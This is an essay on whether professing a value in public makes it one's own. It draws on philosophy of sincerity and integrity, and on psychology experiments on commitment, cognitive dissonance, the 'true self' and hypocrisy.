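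Reporting progress after the announcement may matter more than the announcement itself. Harkin, Webb and colleagues reviewed 138 experiments with 19,951 people in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016) and found that prompting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals. It helped more when people reported their results or made them public, for example by weighing themselves at a weight-loss class. On this evidence, the drinker would do better with a friend who asks him every week how he is getting on than with one who only heard the vow.

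There is less evidence about pledges to uphold a value. *Lessons and Future Directions for a Gender Equity Pledge Campaign* describes a campaign at a large academic medical centre. In a follow-up survey, more than 80 per cent of those who replied said they had fulfilled their pledge, and people who had pledged publicly said so significantly more often. Pledging publicly may have helped them do so, but the most determined people may also have been the most willing to pledge publicly, and those who did may have been reluctant to admit failure. *Norms, prices, and commitment*, a review of field experiments on saving energy, notes that some attempts to use commitments had no effect and calls for studies that isolate the effect of the commitment itself.

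### Are public declarations just cheap signals?

Critics of "virtue signalling" say many people declare their values to win admiration. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke argue that people harm moral discussion when they use it to look impressive, for instance by competing to sound the most outraged. Someone who posts a message about equality may gain admirers without giving anything up, so the message is weak evidence that they care about equality.

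The philosopher Neil Levy defends virtue signalling because he thinks signalling commitment to norms is a central and legitimate function of moral discourse. People need to know whom they can trust to keep a norm, and they learn this partly from what others are willing to say. Levy also thinks it can be useful for many people to repeat the same condemnation, because their agreement gives undecided people a reason to take it seriously.

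Public agreement shows what people think only if they would have disagreed had they thought otherwise. The Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously against Pasternak, but anyone who treated the vote as dozens of independent judgements of *Doctor Zhivago* would have been misled. Fanciullo and Hill raise a different objection in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, arguing that virtue signalling helps moral discussion only to the extent that it is an instance of the broader practice they call norm signalling. An employee can signal a norm by telling her colleagues that the firm should pay women equally, without suggesting that she is more enlightened than they are.

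Levy's defence is more convincing for declarations that others can hold the speaker to. The manager who says she believes in equal pay gives up nothing by saying it, but she will find it more awkward to underpay women afterwards. She would not face that awkwardness if she had said it in a message that nobody could trace to her.

A declaration can also change the pressure on everyone else. In Kuran's model, as Rasmusen explains it, people have thresholds at which they switch sides. A resident who privately wants a car tax of 20 might publicly support 0 when average public opinion is 59, but support 100 once it reaches 60. A few people who speak up can therefore get more timid people to switch sides publicly, whether or not they privately agree. The first employee to say at a meeting that the firm underpays women takes a risk that the tenth does not, so her colleagues have more reason to believe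 she means it.

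## Can professing a value make it one's own?

An employee may tell a meeting that the firm underpays women when she has hardly thought about the subject before. Afterwards, her colleagues treat her as someone who cares about equal pay. They bring her their complaints, ask what she thinks of the next pay round, and notice if she says nothing. A year later, she may care about it a great deal. If so, her private attitude matches her public commitment, but only because the commitment changed the attitude.

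### Rousseau and Diderot on sincerity

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) compares two eighteenth-century writers to explain how professing a value might make it one's own. According to Williams, one of them, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, thought he had a true self that he could see plainly, so to be sincere he only had to tell people about it. In his *Confessions*, Rousseau admitted that he had probably got some dates and events wrong, but he insisted that he could not be mistaken about what he had felt.

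The *Confessions* itself gives reason to doubt him. As a young man, Rousseau stole a ribbon and blamed a friend who worked in the same household, and she lost her job. Decades later, he confessed in print and explained that her name had come to mind because he had meant to give her the ribbon. Williams thinks Rousseau deceived himself in suggesting that friendship somehow excused the accusation, so the confession may have been sincere without being accurate.

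Denis Diderot's dialogue *Rameau's Nephew* is about a man who is just as frank but has no settled self to reveal. Jean-François Rameau, the nephew of a famous composer, lives by flattering the rich, and he cheerfully admits to flattery and lying. He says whatever he is thinking, but his thoughts keep changing. Williams counts him as sincere, but adds that declarations that change too often, and for no reason outside the person, express only "propositional moods" and not beliefs.

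Rameau is an extreme case, but Williams takes Diderot to think that everyone's mind is unsteady to begin with and that dealing with other people steadies it. A woman who says she believes in equal pay only has to check that the belief is there if Rousseau is right, but if Diderot is, she may find several passing thoughts, none of which is yet her opinion.

### How a passing thought becomes an opinion

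Williams starts with a spontaneous remark. Suppose a colleague asks the employee over lunch whether the firm should publish everyone's salary. She has never considered it, but it strikes her as a good idea and she says so. She is sincere in the most basic sense, because she says what occurs to her without holding anything back.

Her colleague can now rely on what she said. He may raise the idea with management because he expects her to back him. She relies on what he tells her about his own views in the same way, so both benefit from being fairly predictable. Williams thinks people learn to present themselves as having moderately steady views as they grow up among others who need to know where they stand, rather than by working this out for themselves.

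When the subject comes up again, she therefore stands by what she said. She keeps presenting herself, first to other people and then to herself, as someone who thinks firms should publish salaries, until eventually she does think so. If she is unsure when her colleague first asks, his reliance on her may make her think harder, and she may make up her own mind in deciding what she can responsibly tell him.

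The Swedish experiments on choice blindness offer some support for Williams's account, because participants' views tended to move towards answers they had argued for but never given. The experiments tested only part of his account, though, because nobody was relying on what the participants said.

Williams applies this explanation to judgments of people, interpretations of the past, and moral or political outlooks, but not to every belief. The employee's memory of where she parked, for example, is steady because it depends on where the car is, whatever her colleagues expect of her. On the subjects the explanation does cover, Williams quotes Diderot's remark that our real opinion is "the one to which we have most regularly returned". By that standard, someone who often wavers about equality can still believe in it.

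Desires can settle in a similar way. A man who says he can't take a skiing holiday in January may mean that he would have to give up his job or spend his savings. The holiday remains a wish because of his other commitments. Talking to someone else can help him decide which wishes to act on, partly because the other person doesn't share them. This resembles the idea that people construct preferences when asked for them, but it can take years of conversation instead of a single question.

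Havel's greengrocer is not a counterexample, although he has displayed the same slogan for years, his superiors rely on him to do so, and he still doesn't care about the unity of the workers. He never sincerely declared that he did, so there was no passing conviction for other people to steady. His superiors also rely only on his obedience, and wouldn't complain if they learned that he found the slogan boring.

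A steady opinion isn't necessarily a value either. The employee could say for years that firms should publish salaries without caring much about it. She would value openness about pay if she also judged herself by it, for instance by feeling uneasy when she kept quiet about her own bonus.

### Fantasy and coercion

Professing a value can help make it one's own, so it is tempting to profess a value one only wishes one had. Williams regards this wishful thinking as a serious risk. Friends can correct it, since they may not share the wish, but they can also encourage it. For example, friends who tell one another they are brave may all come to believe it, even if none of them has done anything brave.

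The risk is greater when a person's whole identity is at stake. Williams thinks someone would be in a bad way if membership of a golf club became his identity, because an identity has to affect much more of a person's life. Neither choice alone nor discovering a fact about oneself is enough to create an identity. For example, many assimilated Jews had always known that they were Jewish, but in the 1930s came to feel that they could not honestly go on as though it made no difference. Williams calls this acknowledgement. He contrasts them with the hero of Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain*, who is black, finds at university that others expect him to belong to a "we", and wants nothing to do with it.

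Other people may apply pressure too. Williams remarks drily that people often need "some vigorous help in discovering their identity". He thinks several questions arise about any such identity:

- Does it make sense in view of the needs and the understanding of themselves that the person already has?
- Do the institutions that represent it act in good faith?
- How coercive are the social forces pushing the person towards it?
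- Are the people who share it really as the person imagines them?

A greengrocer might have joined the party at twenty out of sincere belief, but the party punished people who left, and many of his fellow members may have joined for the sake of their careers. A drinker who starts to call himself a recovering alcoholic at a weekly meeting is in a better position. The description fits what he already knows about his drinking, he can stop attending, and he soon learns what the other members are like.

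Williams adds that a life built on such an identity can go badly without showing that the identity was false. If the drinker stays sober and then loses his job because the factory closes, he has no reason to think he was wrong to care about sobriety. But if a man entered a monastery and realised after ten years that he had only wanted to get away from his family, his disappointment would count against the belief that this life was his own.

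### Making up one's mind and living up to it

Other philosophers have explained how declaring an attitude can do more than describe it. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran points out that people usually answer the question "Do you believe in equal pay?" by thinking about pay, not by examining themselves. Their conclusion becomes their belief, and they take responsibility for it by avowing it. Moran contrasts this with a woman in therapy who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she is angry with her dead father for abandoning her. She can report the anger as the analyst could, but she cannot avow it if she doesn't think her father did anything wrong.

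Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop and then finds himself near a gaming table. The gambler could treat his resolution as a fact about himself and try to predict from his history whether it will hold. But his history cannot settle the matter, because he still has to decide whether to gamble. The drinker is in the same position whenever someone offers him whisky. He bound himself by his vow, but he still has to renew his resolution to keep it.

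An avowal of this kind doesn't require an audience. It settles what a person judges to be true, but it doesn't always change their other attitudes or reactions. Frank can sincerely avow that women and men are equally suited to careers, because he concludes this when he thinks about it, and still distrust what his female colleagues tell him in a meeting.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people can speak with authority about their own minds largely because they can regulate themselves, acting and thinking in ways that make what they have said come true. A weather forecaster who predicts sunshine can't make it happen, but a father who says he is patient with his children can take a deep breath when one of them spills the milk. If he shouts, his wife can remind him of what he said, and he can apologise or admit that he is less patient than he thought. If he does neither and keeps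 shouting, people will stop taking his word for what he is like. In McGeer's account, then, Frank has a declaration to live up to, and he could ask a colleague to check his appraisals.

Both accounts fit someone who already sees the point of a value. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who do not see it yet. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The student can't be acting on a love she doesn't yet have, and she may struggle to stay awake through a symphony. But if she only wanted an easy grade, she would not be trying to acquire the value at all. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she only partly grasps. She knows her grasp is poor, so she welcomes correction from people who understand music better.

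A student who is still learning to love classical music exaggerates if she tells her friends that she loves it, but she is not necessarily a hypocrite. A snob might sit through the same symphony and say the same thing, but his aim is to impress his employer rather than to learn to love the music. At first, even the student may find it hard to tell which aim she has, since she might be a snob who prefers to think of herself as an aspirant. What she does later is better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who places great importance on writing a novel, puts it off for years, and abandons it after one difficult attempt at the first chapter. That person may have enjoyed the thought of being a novelist more than they valued writing.

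### Standing by one's judgment

Cheshire Calhoun, who objected to requiring wholeheartedness, thinks people owe it to one another to stand by their views. In "Standing for Something" (1995), she argues that someone with integrity acts as one member of a community trying to work out what is worth doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people who lie about their views, recant them under pressure or sell them out for rewards usually fail to treat their own judgment as something that should matter to others. Soviet writers who admired *Doctor Zhivago* but voted to denounce its author withheld a judgment that other readers could have used. Calhoun allows for special circumstances, and the danger these writers faced may be one.

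Calhoun also thinks that integrity requires proper respect for other people's judgment, and that fanatics lack this respect. According to the encyclopedia, however, it is unclear what proper respect involves, since the people most admired for their integrity often refused to give way when almost everyone around them disagreed.

In a review of Calhoun's paper, Weithman (1995) asks who belongs to this community of deliberators. Calhoun's examples include Galileo and Luther, whose judgments still matter to people centuries later. Most people would be deceiving themselves if they thought their own opinions were that important. At the other extreme, a woman's decision to secretly read someone's diary may matter to no fellow deliberator, and Weithman asks whether integrity requires anything of her. People can also be wrong about which community they belong to. A councillor might belong to a community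 of deliberators in his town but sincerely think his judgment matters only to his church. If he acts as though it matters to the town, he goes against his own judgment, and if he doesn't, he fails Calhoun's test.

Calhoun could answer the point about Galileo by saying that a workplace or a family is enough of a community for most people. The diary is a better objection, because it suggests that integrity doesn't always depend on other people. Weithman also argues that standing by a judgment is a virtue only if the judgment is true, so a conscientious Nazi who sticks to his beliefs shows no integrity. That may be right about integrity, but the Nazi's beliefs could still be his values. Standing by a judgment for years, despite hardship, is evidence that a person holds it, whether or not it deserves respect.

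### Compliance, identification and internalisation

These accounts explain how people could come to hold what they profess, and psychologists have tried to find out when this happens. In 1958 the American social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways people accept influence. In compliance, they go along with something to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. In identification, they adopt it because it is part of a relationship that matters to them, as when a new recruit takes on the opinions of an officer he admires. In internalisation, they adopt it because it fits values they already have. Internalisation is thus how a norm first followed under outside pressure becomes one's own, although Kelman also used the word for opinions that nobody had been pressed to adopt.

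Kelman tested the distinction in the spring of 1954 with first-year students at a black college in the United States, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. They heard a recorded interview in which a speaker argued that some private black colleges should stay all black even if segregation became illegal. For some students, the speaker was the head of a foundation that could withdraw the college's money. For others, he was a popular student leader, or a professor expert in the subject. The students then filled in three questionnaires. They expected the speaker to see the first. The second was anonymous, and the third came a week or more later in a different setting.

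Students who had heard the head of the foundation agreed with him mainly when they thought he would see their answers. Those who had heard the student leader still agreed on the anonymous questionnaire, but less so later, when he was no longer on their minds. Agreement with the professor lasted best. An anonymous questionnaire could therefore expose compliance but not identification, because the students who admired the student leader really agreed with him at the time. However, Kelman measured opinions on one issue after a single recording, which the students had listened to without professing anything themselves.

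Kelman later gave more weight to what people do. In *The Role of Action in Attitude Change* (1980), he argues that significant changes of attitude always happen in the context of action, especially action that is public, hard to reverse and part of a longer commitment. By these criteria, a binding pledge to give an organisation part of one's income is a stronger action than a single anonymous donation. People may act this way because of an attitude they already hold, but they may also do so to try out a new one, much as Callard's music student does.

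His main example is Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977. Kelman was in the city the evening Sadat arrived and saw Israelis clap and cheer as the official cars passed, although Egypt was still technically an enemy. Before the visit, about 40 per cent of Israelis believed that Egypt really wanted peace; in an early poll afterwards, 90 per cent did. Opinion slipped back as the negotiations ran into trouble, and there was no sign that Israelis had also warmed to the Palestinians.

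Sadat's arrival was strong evidence that Egypt wanted peace, so Israelis might have changed their minds without cheering in the street. Kelman accepts that the event supplied the new information, but thinks taking part made that information more vivid and personal. He also admits that his claim is not strictly testable, since he could dismiss any exception by calling the change of attitude insignificant or the action trivial.

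### Saying what one does not believe

The best-known experiment on whether people come to believe what they say seems the least favourable to the idea, because the participants were lying. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*) gave male students an hour of extremely dull work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the work had been interesting. Later, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked the students how enjoyable the work had been, on a scale from −5 to 5. Each group had 20 students.

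The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students paid $1 to tell the lie gave the work an average rating of 1.35, while those paid $20 and those who told no lie both rated it slightly below zero. Leon Festinger attributed the difference to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that do not fit together. Students paid only $1 could not excuse the lie by pointing to the money, as those paid $20 could, but they could feel better by deciding that the work had been quite interesting.

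Psychologists later varied how free people felt instead of how much they earned, and usually asked them to write an essay against their own opinion. The standard finding was that people moved towards what they had written if they felt they could have refused, and moved less if they felt obliged. This would help in comparing the drinker with the greengrocer, because professing something freely would change a person's private attitude and professing it under heavy pressure would not.

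The largest test of this finding did not confirm it. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, nearly all of them students. Most laboratories told participants that their university was considering a fee increase. One group had to write arguments for the increase. A second group wrote the same kind of arguments after an experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group wrote about other policies. Everyone then rated their agreement with the proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

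| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the proposal (1–9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded of their freedom | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, simply told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but made no difference to their opinions. Arguing for the proposal made a small difference, but students who had argued for it still strongly opposed it on average. Students who had not argued for it changed about half as much. Vaidis and colleagues think the students may have persuaded themselves by coming up with arguments. Discomfort is a less convincing explanation, because the students who felt most conflicted while arguing for the proposal supported it least.

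Critics replied that the students who were simply told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough for dissonance to affect them too. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the team answer that such groups gave even higher ratings in nine earlier studies, which researchers still interpreted as support for the theory. They also reviewed 104 studies of this kind. The groups averaged about 17 people, whereas detecting a typical effect in social psychology would take about 86. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which would have made it harder to report only the analyses that worked.

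The classic evidence is therefore much weaker than textbooks long suggested. The replication did not compare small payments with large ones, so it did not directly test the 1959 result, but that result comes from groups of only 20 people. Psychologists no longer have good experimental grounds for saying that people come to believe a statement because they felt free to refuse to make it. These findings do not refute Williams, because his explanation starts with a sincere remark that other people rely on over time, and these students did not mean what they wrote.

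### Playing a part in front of others

The psychologist Dianne Tice came closer to Williams's question in three experiments, published in 1992, that compared the same performance with and without an audience. Students answered questions about themselves to give a particular impression, such as being emotionally stable or outgoing. Some did so in front of another person who could identify them, and others anonymously. In *Reflected Appraisal Through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*, Wallace and Tice use the term "reflected appraisal" for the way people's views of themselves depend on how they think others see them.

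Afterwards, the students who had performed publicly described themselves as more like the part they had played than the anonymous students did. The change also affected how they behaved towards other people. In the last experiment, the change was greater when the students had felt free to choose, had drawn on their own experiences and expected to meet their audience again.

These results fit Williams's account well, since an audience that people will meet again can hold them to what they said. They call for some caution, though, because the experiments come from the same period as many of the dissonance studies, and freedom to choose made no difference in the large replication. Tice also measured the change soon afterwards, and calling oneself outgoing is very different from valuing something. The experiments by Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that people can come to see themselves differently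 without doing any more to live up to that self-image.

### Value, habit, resentment and self-deception

Professing a value seems most likely to make it the speaker's own when they are already somewhat drawn to it and have a reason for it that they can accept. It also helps if others rely on what the speaker said and object when they fall short, and if the speaker keeps acting on the value and learns what it involves. The employee who spoke up about pay meets these conditions if her colleagues bring her their payslips and she spends her evenings comparing them. Some of these conditions are better supported than others. Kelman's study gives some evidence that reasons matter, and Tice's gives some evidence that a continuing audience does. The claim that acting on the value matters rests more on arguments by McGeer and Callard than on experiments.

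Being free to refuse still matters, even if it doesn't change people's opinions in the laboratory. People who are free can withdraw what they said if they learn they were wrong, so if they stand by it, they probably have a reason.

Without these conditions, repetition may produce only a habit. A boy who says grace at every family meal may leave home and stop without noticing. If his sister said it just as often and found that she was grateful for her food, she might go on saying it alone.

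People are more likely to become resentful when they keep living up to a value that never comes to appeal to them. In Diderot's dialogue, Rameau says that the pious are so often hard and unsociable because they have "imposed on themselves a task that is unnatural to them". He has a motive for thinking so, since he doesn't intend to be virtuous himself. But Williams agrees that steadiness can leave people frustrated and bitter. A man who has told everyone that he gladly gave up his career to look after his mother may find it harder every year to say that he is unhappy. His relatives rely on him, as Williams's account requires, and their reliance keeps him in the role without making him value it.

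Self-deception is harder to recognise, because the person sincerely professes the value and enjoys doing so. It thrives among people who share the same wish and never ask one another for anything difficult. The employee may wonder whether she is deceiving herself if her colleagues admire her for what she says about equal pay and she has never had to give anything up for it. She would learn more from how she responded if she moved to a firm where nobody had heard her views and found that she earned more than the woman at the next desk.

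## How do people judge someone whose private and public sides conflict?

Mark Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a cure for their sexual orientation. He was gay himself and constantly fought desires he thought sinful, according to the Uehiro Centre's *What is my "true self"?*. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2011) remarks in The New York Times that many people would tell Pierpont to look deep within and be true to himself. They agree much less about what he should then do. Some would expect him to stop preaching and accept his desires, while others think his faith is the deepest part of him and that he is true to himself when he resists them.

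Knobe and several psychologists have run experiments on how people choose between the two sides of someone like Pierpont. The results also matter to the philosophical debate, because many arguments about Huck Finn or the unwilling addict start from what seems obvious to readers.

### People pick the side they approve of

In *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*, Knobe describes an experiment he ran with the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom. Each participant read one of two stories about a man called Mark. In one, Mark is an evangelical Christian who coaches people in resisting same-sex desire and openly admits that he feels it himself. In the other, he is a secular humanist who coaches people in overcoming prejudice against gay people and openly admits that he sometimes feels disgust towards them. The researchers asked participants whether Mark's belief was part of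 his true self, and then whether they themselves were liberal or conservative.

Liberals tended to say that Mark's belief belonged to his true self when he was the humanist but not when he was the preacher, and conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people identified the true self with considered judgement, they would have chosen his belief in both stories, and if they identified it with gut feeling, they would have rejected his belief in both. Knobe concludes that people take the true self to be whichever side they consider morally good. Strohminger and colleagues describe a less clear-cut result for the humanist, since many participants thought that his principle and his disgust both belonged to his true self.

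Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) also carried out two simpler studies, with 130 and 201 participants, about people who had changed. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. In the first study, each participant read about four people who had changed for the better, four for the worse and four in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants then said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four good changes and 2.1 of the four bad ones to the true self. The effect size for this difference was about half that in the original study.

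In one story, about alcoholism, 65 per cent of participants attributed the change to the person's true self when it was for the better, compared with 35 per cent when it was for the worse. Many people would therefore say that the drinker's real self is the sober one, but their answer may depend more on their approval of sobriety than on anything they know about him.

The tendency has limits. For half of the bad changes, more participants attributed the change to the true self than to the surface self, so they did not think everyone is good deep down. The pattern reversed for a boss, with 59 per cent attributing a change for the worse to the true self and 44 per cent attributing a change for the better to it. Participants may have suspected that a boss who suddenly becomes nicer wants something from the staff.

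In the second study, some people in the stories had moved towards liberal values, for example by giving up sexism, and others had moved towards conservative ones, for example by becoming religious. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each person's true self had emerged. Lee and Feldman found that both political groups saw more of the true self in changes they would welcome:

| Direction of the change | Average rating by liberals | Average rating by conservatives |
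|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

This difference was much larger than in the original study. One reason may be that Lee and Feldman let participants call themselves independent, whereas those in the original study had to choose between liberal and conservative.

Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted prevailing social norms. Participants saw slightly more of the true self in changes that fitted those norms. The correlations were weak, but they don't support the idea that people seem most themselves when they defy convention.

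Wishful thinking about oneself cannot fully explain the belief in a good true self, because participants were judging strangers. Strohminger makes this point in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, in reply to critics who suggested that the belief protects people's own reputations. Strohminger and colleagues also cite research that found the belief in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and among people with a low opinion of humanity. Similarly, people think rock bands and academic conferences remain more themselves when they improve than when they get worse.

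### Does endorsing a desire make it seem one's own?

Philosophers such as Frankfurt say that an unwilling addict's craving is not fully her own because she rejects it. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, thinks this is the wrong explanation of why readers agree. He imagines Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people say the craving is not part of her true self. In his reversed case, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and fit in with her friends. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, yet people tend to count the aversion as part of her true self.

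Knobe tests the effect of endorsement by itself with a case in which neither desire is morally better than the other. In this version, Sandra is a student who keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, but whenever she thinks about it, she concludes that she should be studying another. Knobe reports that most people think the desire she endorses is less a part of her true self than the one that keeps her up at night.

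*The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports a study that made a similar comparison. About 1,200 people considered decisions in which someone's head favoured an action and their gut opposed it, or the reverse. Some actions were harmless, such as buying a sandwich, and others were wrong, such as stealing one. Participants rated whether the person truly preferred to act, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference. The average rating was 3.44 when the gut favoured acting and 3.18 when the head did. The difference between harmless actions (3.98) and wrong ones (2.63) was about five times as large, and it was larger still when participants imagined making the decision themselves.

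People do not seem to realise that they judge this way. When the researchers asked another 200 people what reveals a person's true preference in a moral decision, 56 per cent said gut instinct and 30 per cent said careful thought. Fewer than 12 per cent said it was whatever is good or right. *Deciding to be authentic* likewise reports five experiments in which people associated authenticity with intuitive choice. The theory people state resembles Rousseau's, but they often don't apply it when morality is involved.

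These results weaken one reason for believing Frankfurt, which is that his explanation seems to fit cases like the unwilling addict so well. Most of his readers also think addiction is bad for people, and that belief could be why the explanation seems to fit. The results do not refute him, because he was explaining what makes a desire someone's own, not how the public uses the phrase "true self".

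A defender of endorsement could add that the true self is not the same as what a person values. Sandra may value the subject she thinks worth studying, even if her friends think the other one reflects her true self. That distinction is fair, but Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, note that observers' moral opinions also affect what they think someone values and whether they think the person has shown weakness of will.

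### Is there a true self to be right about?

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though possibly a useful one. This is because what counts as someone's true self depends on the values of the person judging, and no evidence seems able to change that person's mind. For example, a man's sister can maintain that he is good deep down even if he has been cruel to everyone he has met for forty years.

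Sparby, Edelhäuser and Weger (2019), in *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*, reply that biased beliefs about something do not show that it is unreal. If there is a true self, people can be mistaken about it, just as someone who values money can wrongly think he is rich. They also argue that evidence is relevant. Even one act of kindness would show that the cruel man has some capacity for good, and people who have reformed after years of bad conduct show that someone's behaviour over a short period can mislead.

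The first part of this reply is correct. If people's judgments about the true self reflect only their own values, those judgments are no guide to what it is, but a true self may still exist. However, nobody should keep relying on such judgments, and Sparby and colleagues do not offer an alternative that would settle Pierpont's case. They admit that a capacity for evil is as easy to find in people as a capacity for good, so they suggest that the true self is whatever unifies a whole life, including its failures. Pierpont's desire and his faith are both part of his life, so this definition favours neither.

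What Pierpont valued depends on what he cared about and judged himself by, not on a true self. He said of his desires, "I hate sin, just like God hates sin." If that is how he judged himself, then he valued what he preached, whether or not he was right to. Proponents of preference inversion would ask whether threats had taught him to judge himself that way. Liberals and conservatives could investigate that question about his history together without first agreeing about homosexuality.

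### Changing sides in the familiar cases

Most readers side with the greengrocer's indifference, the drinker's pledge and the egalitarian's principles. The experiments suggest they may do so only because they prefer indifference to communist slogans, sobriety to drunkenness and equality to prejudice. One way to check is to keep the structure of each case but reverse which side seems morally better.

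Suppose a shopkeeper displays a poster against racism only because his landlord sent it and might raise the rent if he took it down. Most people presumably approve of the message, but they would still hesitate to say that he holds the value it expresses. The original judgment about the greengrocer's sign therefore seems to depend on why he displayed it.

The judgment about the drinker holds up less well when the promise is to become more ruthless. A young man might promise his gang that he will stop feeling sorry for the people they rob. He makes the promise freely, wants his ruthlessness to win, and is angry with himself whenever pity returns. His promise has the same structure as the pledge to stop drinking, but many readers would say that the pity is the real him. These readers must either find another difference between the two men or accept that their judgment of the drinker depended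 largely on their approval of sobriety. A whole-self theorist could look for that difference in how well pity fits with everything else the young man cares about.

Surveys of ordinary judgement can show what people mean by phrases such as "deep down", help predict how an audience will react to someone like Pierpont, and give philosophers reason to suspect that an intuition has the wrong source. But they cannot establish that the majority is right about him. If a town became more conservative, more of its residents might think that his faith was his true self, even though he had not changed.

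### Weakness, insincerity and self-deception

People often call someone a hypocrite when they discover that the person has not lived up to a public commitment. The philosopher Benjamin Rossi's commitment account of hypocrisy (2018) helps to separate hypocrites from people who merely fail. It focuses on whether the commitment to a norm that people express, for instance by blaming others for breaking it, differs from the commitment they have.

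Three men each tell their families that they will never drink again, and each later has a whisky in a hotel bar. The first meant what he said and still judges himself by it, but gives in to a craving. He is weak-willed, but he does have the commitment he expressed. The second is insincere, because he never intended to quit and only wanted his wife to stop complaining. The third sincerely believes he has quit, but always finds a reason why the current glass does not count. He deceives himself about his commitment, and so misleads his family without lying to them.

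A barman who knew about the promises could not tell the three men apart, but he would learn more from what they said about another man's drinking. If the second man lectures his brother about alcohol, he blames his brother by a standard he does not apply to himself. The first man may also warn his brother, but he would have to admit that the warning applies to both of them.

### What people dislike about hypocrites

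Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong suggests that one does not commit it. In their experiments, condemning bad behaviour was more convincing evidence of good conduct than a direct claim to behave well. Participants accordingly judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had simply lied about their own conduct. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted doing it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not make participants judge hypocrites less harshly.

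This explains why Mark in the stories, who tells his audience about his desires, seems less hypocritical than a preacher who hides his. It also means that people object to someone getting credit for conduct he or she has not managed, and not to inconsistency by itself.

However, people also see hypocrisy where there is no false signal. *Private good deeds that appear to compensate for bad public behaviour* (Young, 2020) describes seven studies by Kieran O'Connor and colleagues about people who do harm in their jobs and good in private. In one study, 317 people living in London read about cases such as a tobacco company employee who donates to charity. They thought the employee was more hypocritical if he gave to lung cancer research than if he gave to animal welfare. In another study, with 409 people, donations related to the harm made the donor seem more motivated by guilt. Participants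 who saw more guilt in the donor also tended to see more hypocrisy and offer less praise.

The last study, with 1,275 people, was about a man who felt guilty for selling harmful opioids and gave money to the arts. Participants considered him more hypocritical if the gift cleared his conscience than if it brought him no relief. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that people dislike hypocrites for claiming a moral benefit they do not deserve. That could also explain the results of Jordan and colleagues, since an unearned reputation, like an unearned clear conscience, is such a benefit.

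This reaction can mislead people about what someone values, though. An employee who secretly pays for lung cancer research may care about smokers and also need his salary. His donation is better evidence that he cares about them than a gift to an animal shelter would be, although observers think it makes him more of a hypocrite. They would be wrong to infer that he does not care, even if they are right that he should not feel at peace.

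### Ethics professors and meat

If a gap between words and conduct always revealed pretence, many moral philosophers would be pretending. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about topics including voting, charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against observed behaviour. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any issue.

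The results on eating meat are the most striking. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it at least somewhat bad to eat mammal meat regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other departments. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and the three groups did not differ significantly in this respect.

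These totals do not show how many individual ethicists ate meat despite condemning it, since the 40 per cent who did not think eating meat was bad could in principle have eaten all of it. Comparing the groups is more informative. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other departments to disapprove of eating meat, so they should have eaten noticeably less of it if disapproval usually kept people from eating it. In a later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, Schönegger and Wagner also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, but these ethicists did report eating less meat.

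Weakness of will may explain some of the gap, but a person can also hold a norm without giving it much weight. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, not good by an absolute standard. An ethicist who thinks eating beef is slightly wrong, and whose colleagues all eat it, may order a steak without any inner struggle. He is sincere when he says it is wrong, but he does not use the norm much to guide his own conduct, so it is hard to count it among the things he values.

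### Telling a failed commitment from a pretended one

Someone who gives up money, comfort or friends to follow a norm probably cares about it, particularly if they could have broken it without anyone knowing. Public sacrifices are less informative because the person may gain admiration in return. A politician who turns down a tobacco company's donation in front of the cameras, for example, may gain more votes than the money would have bought.

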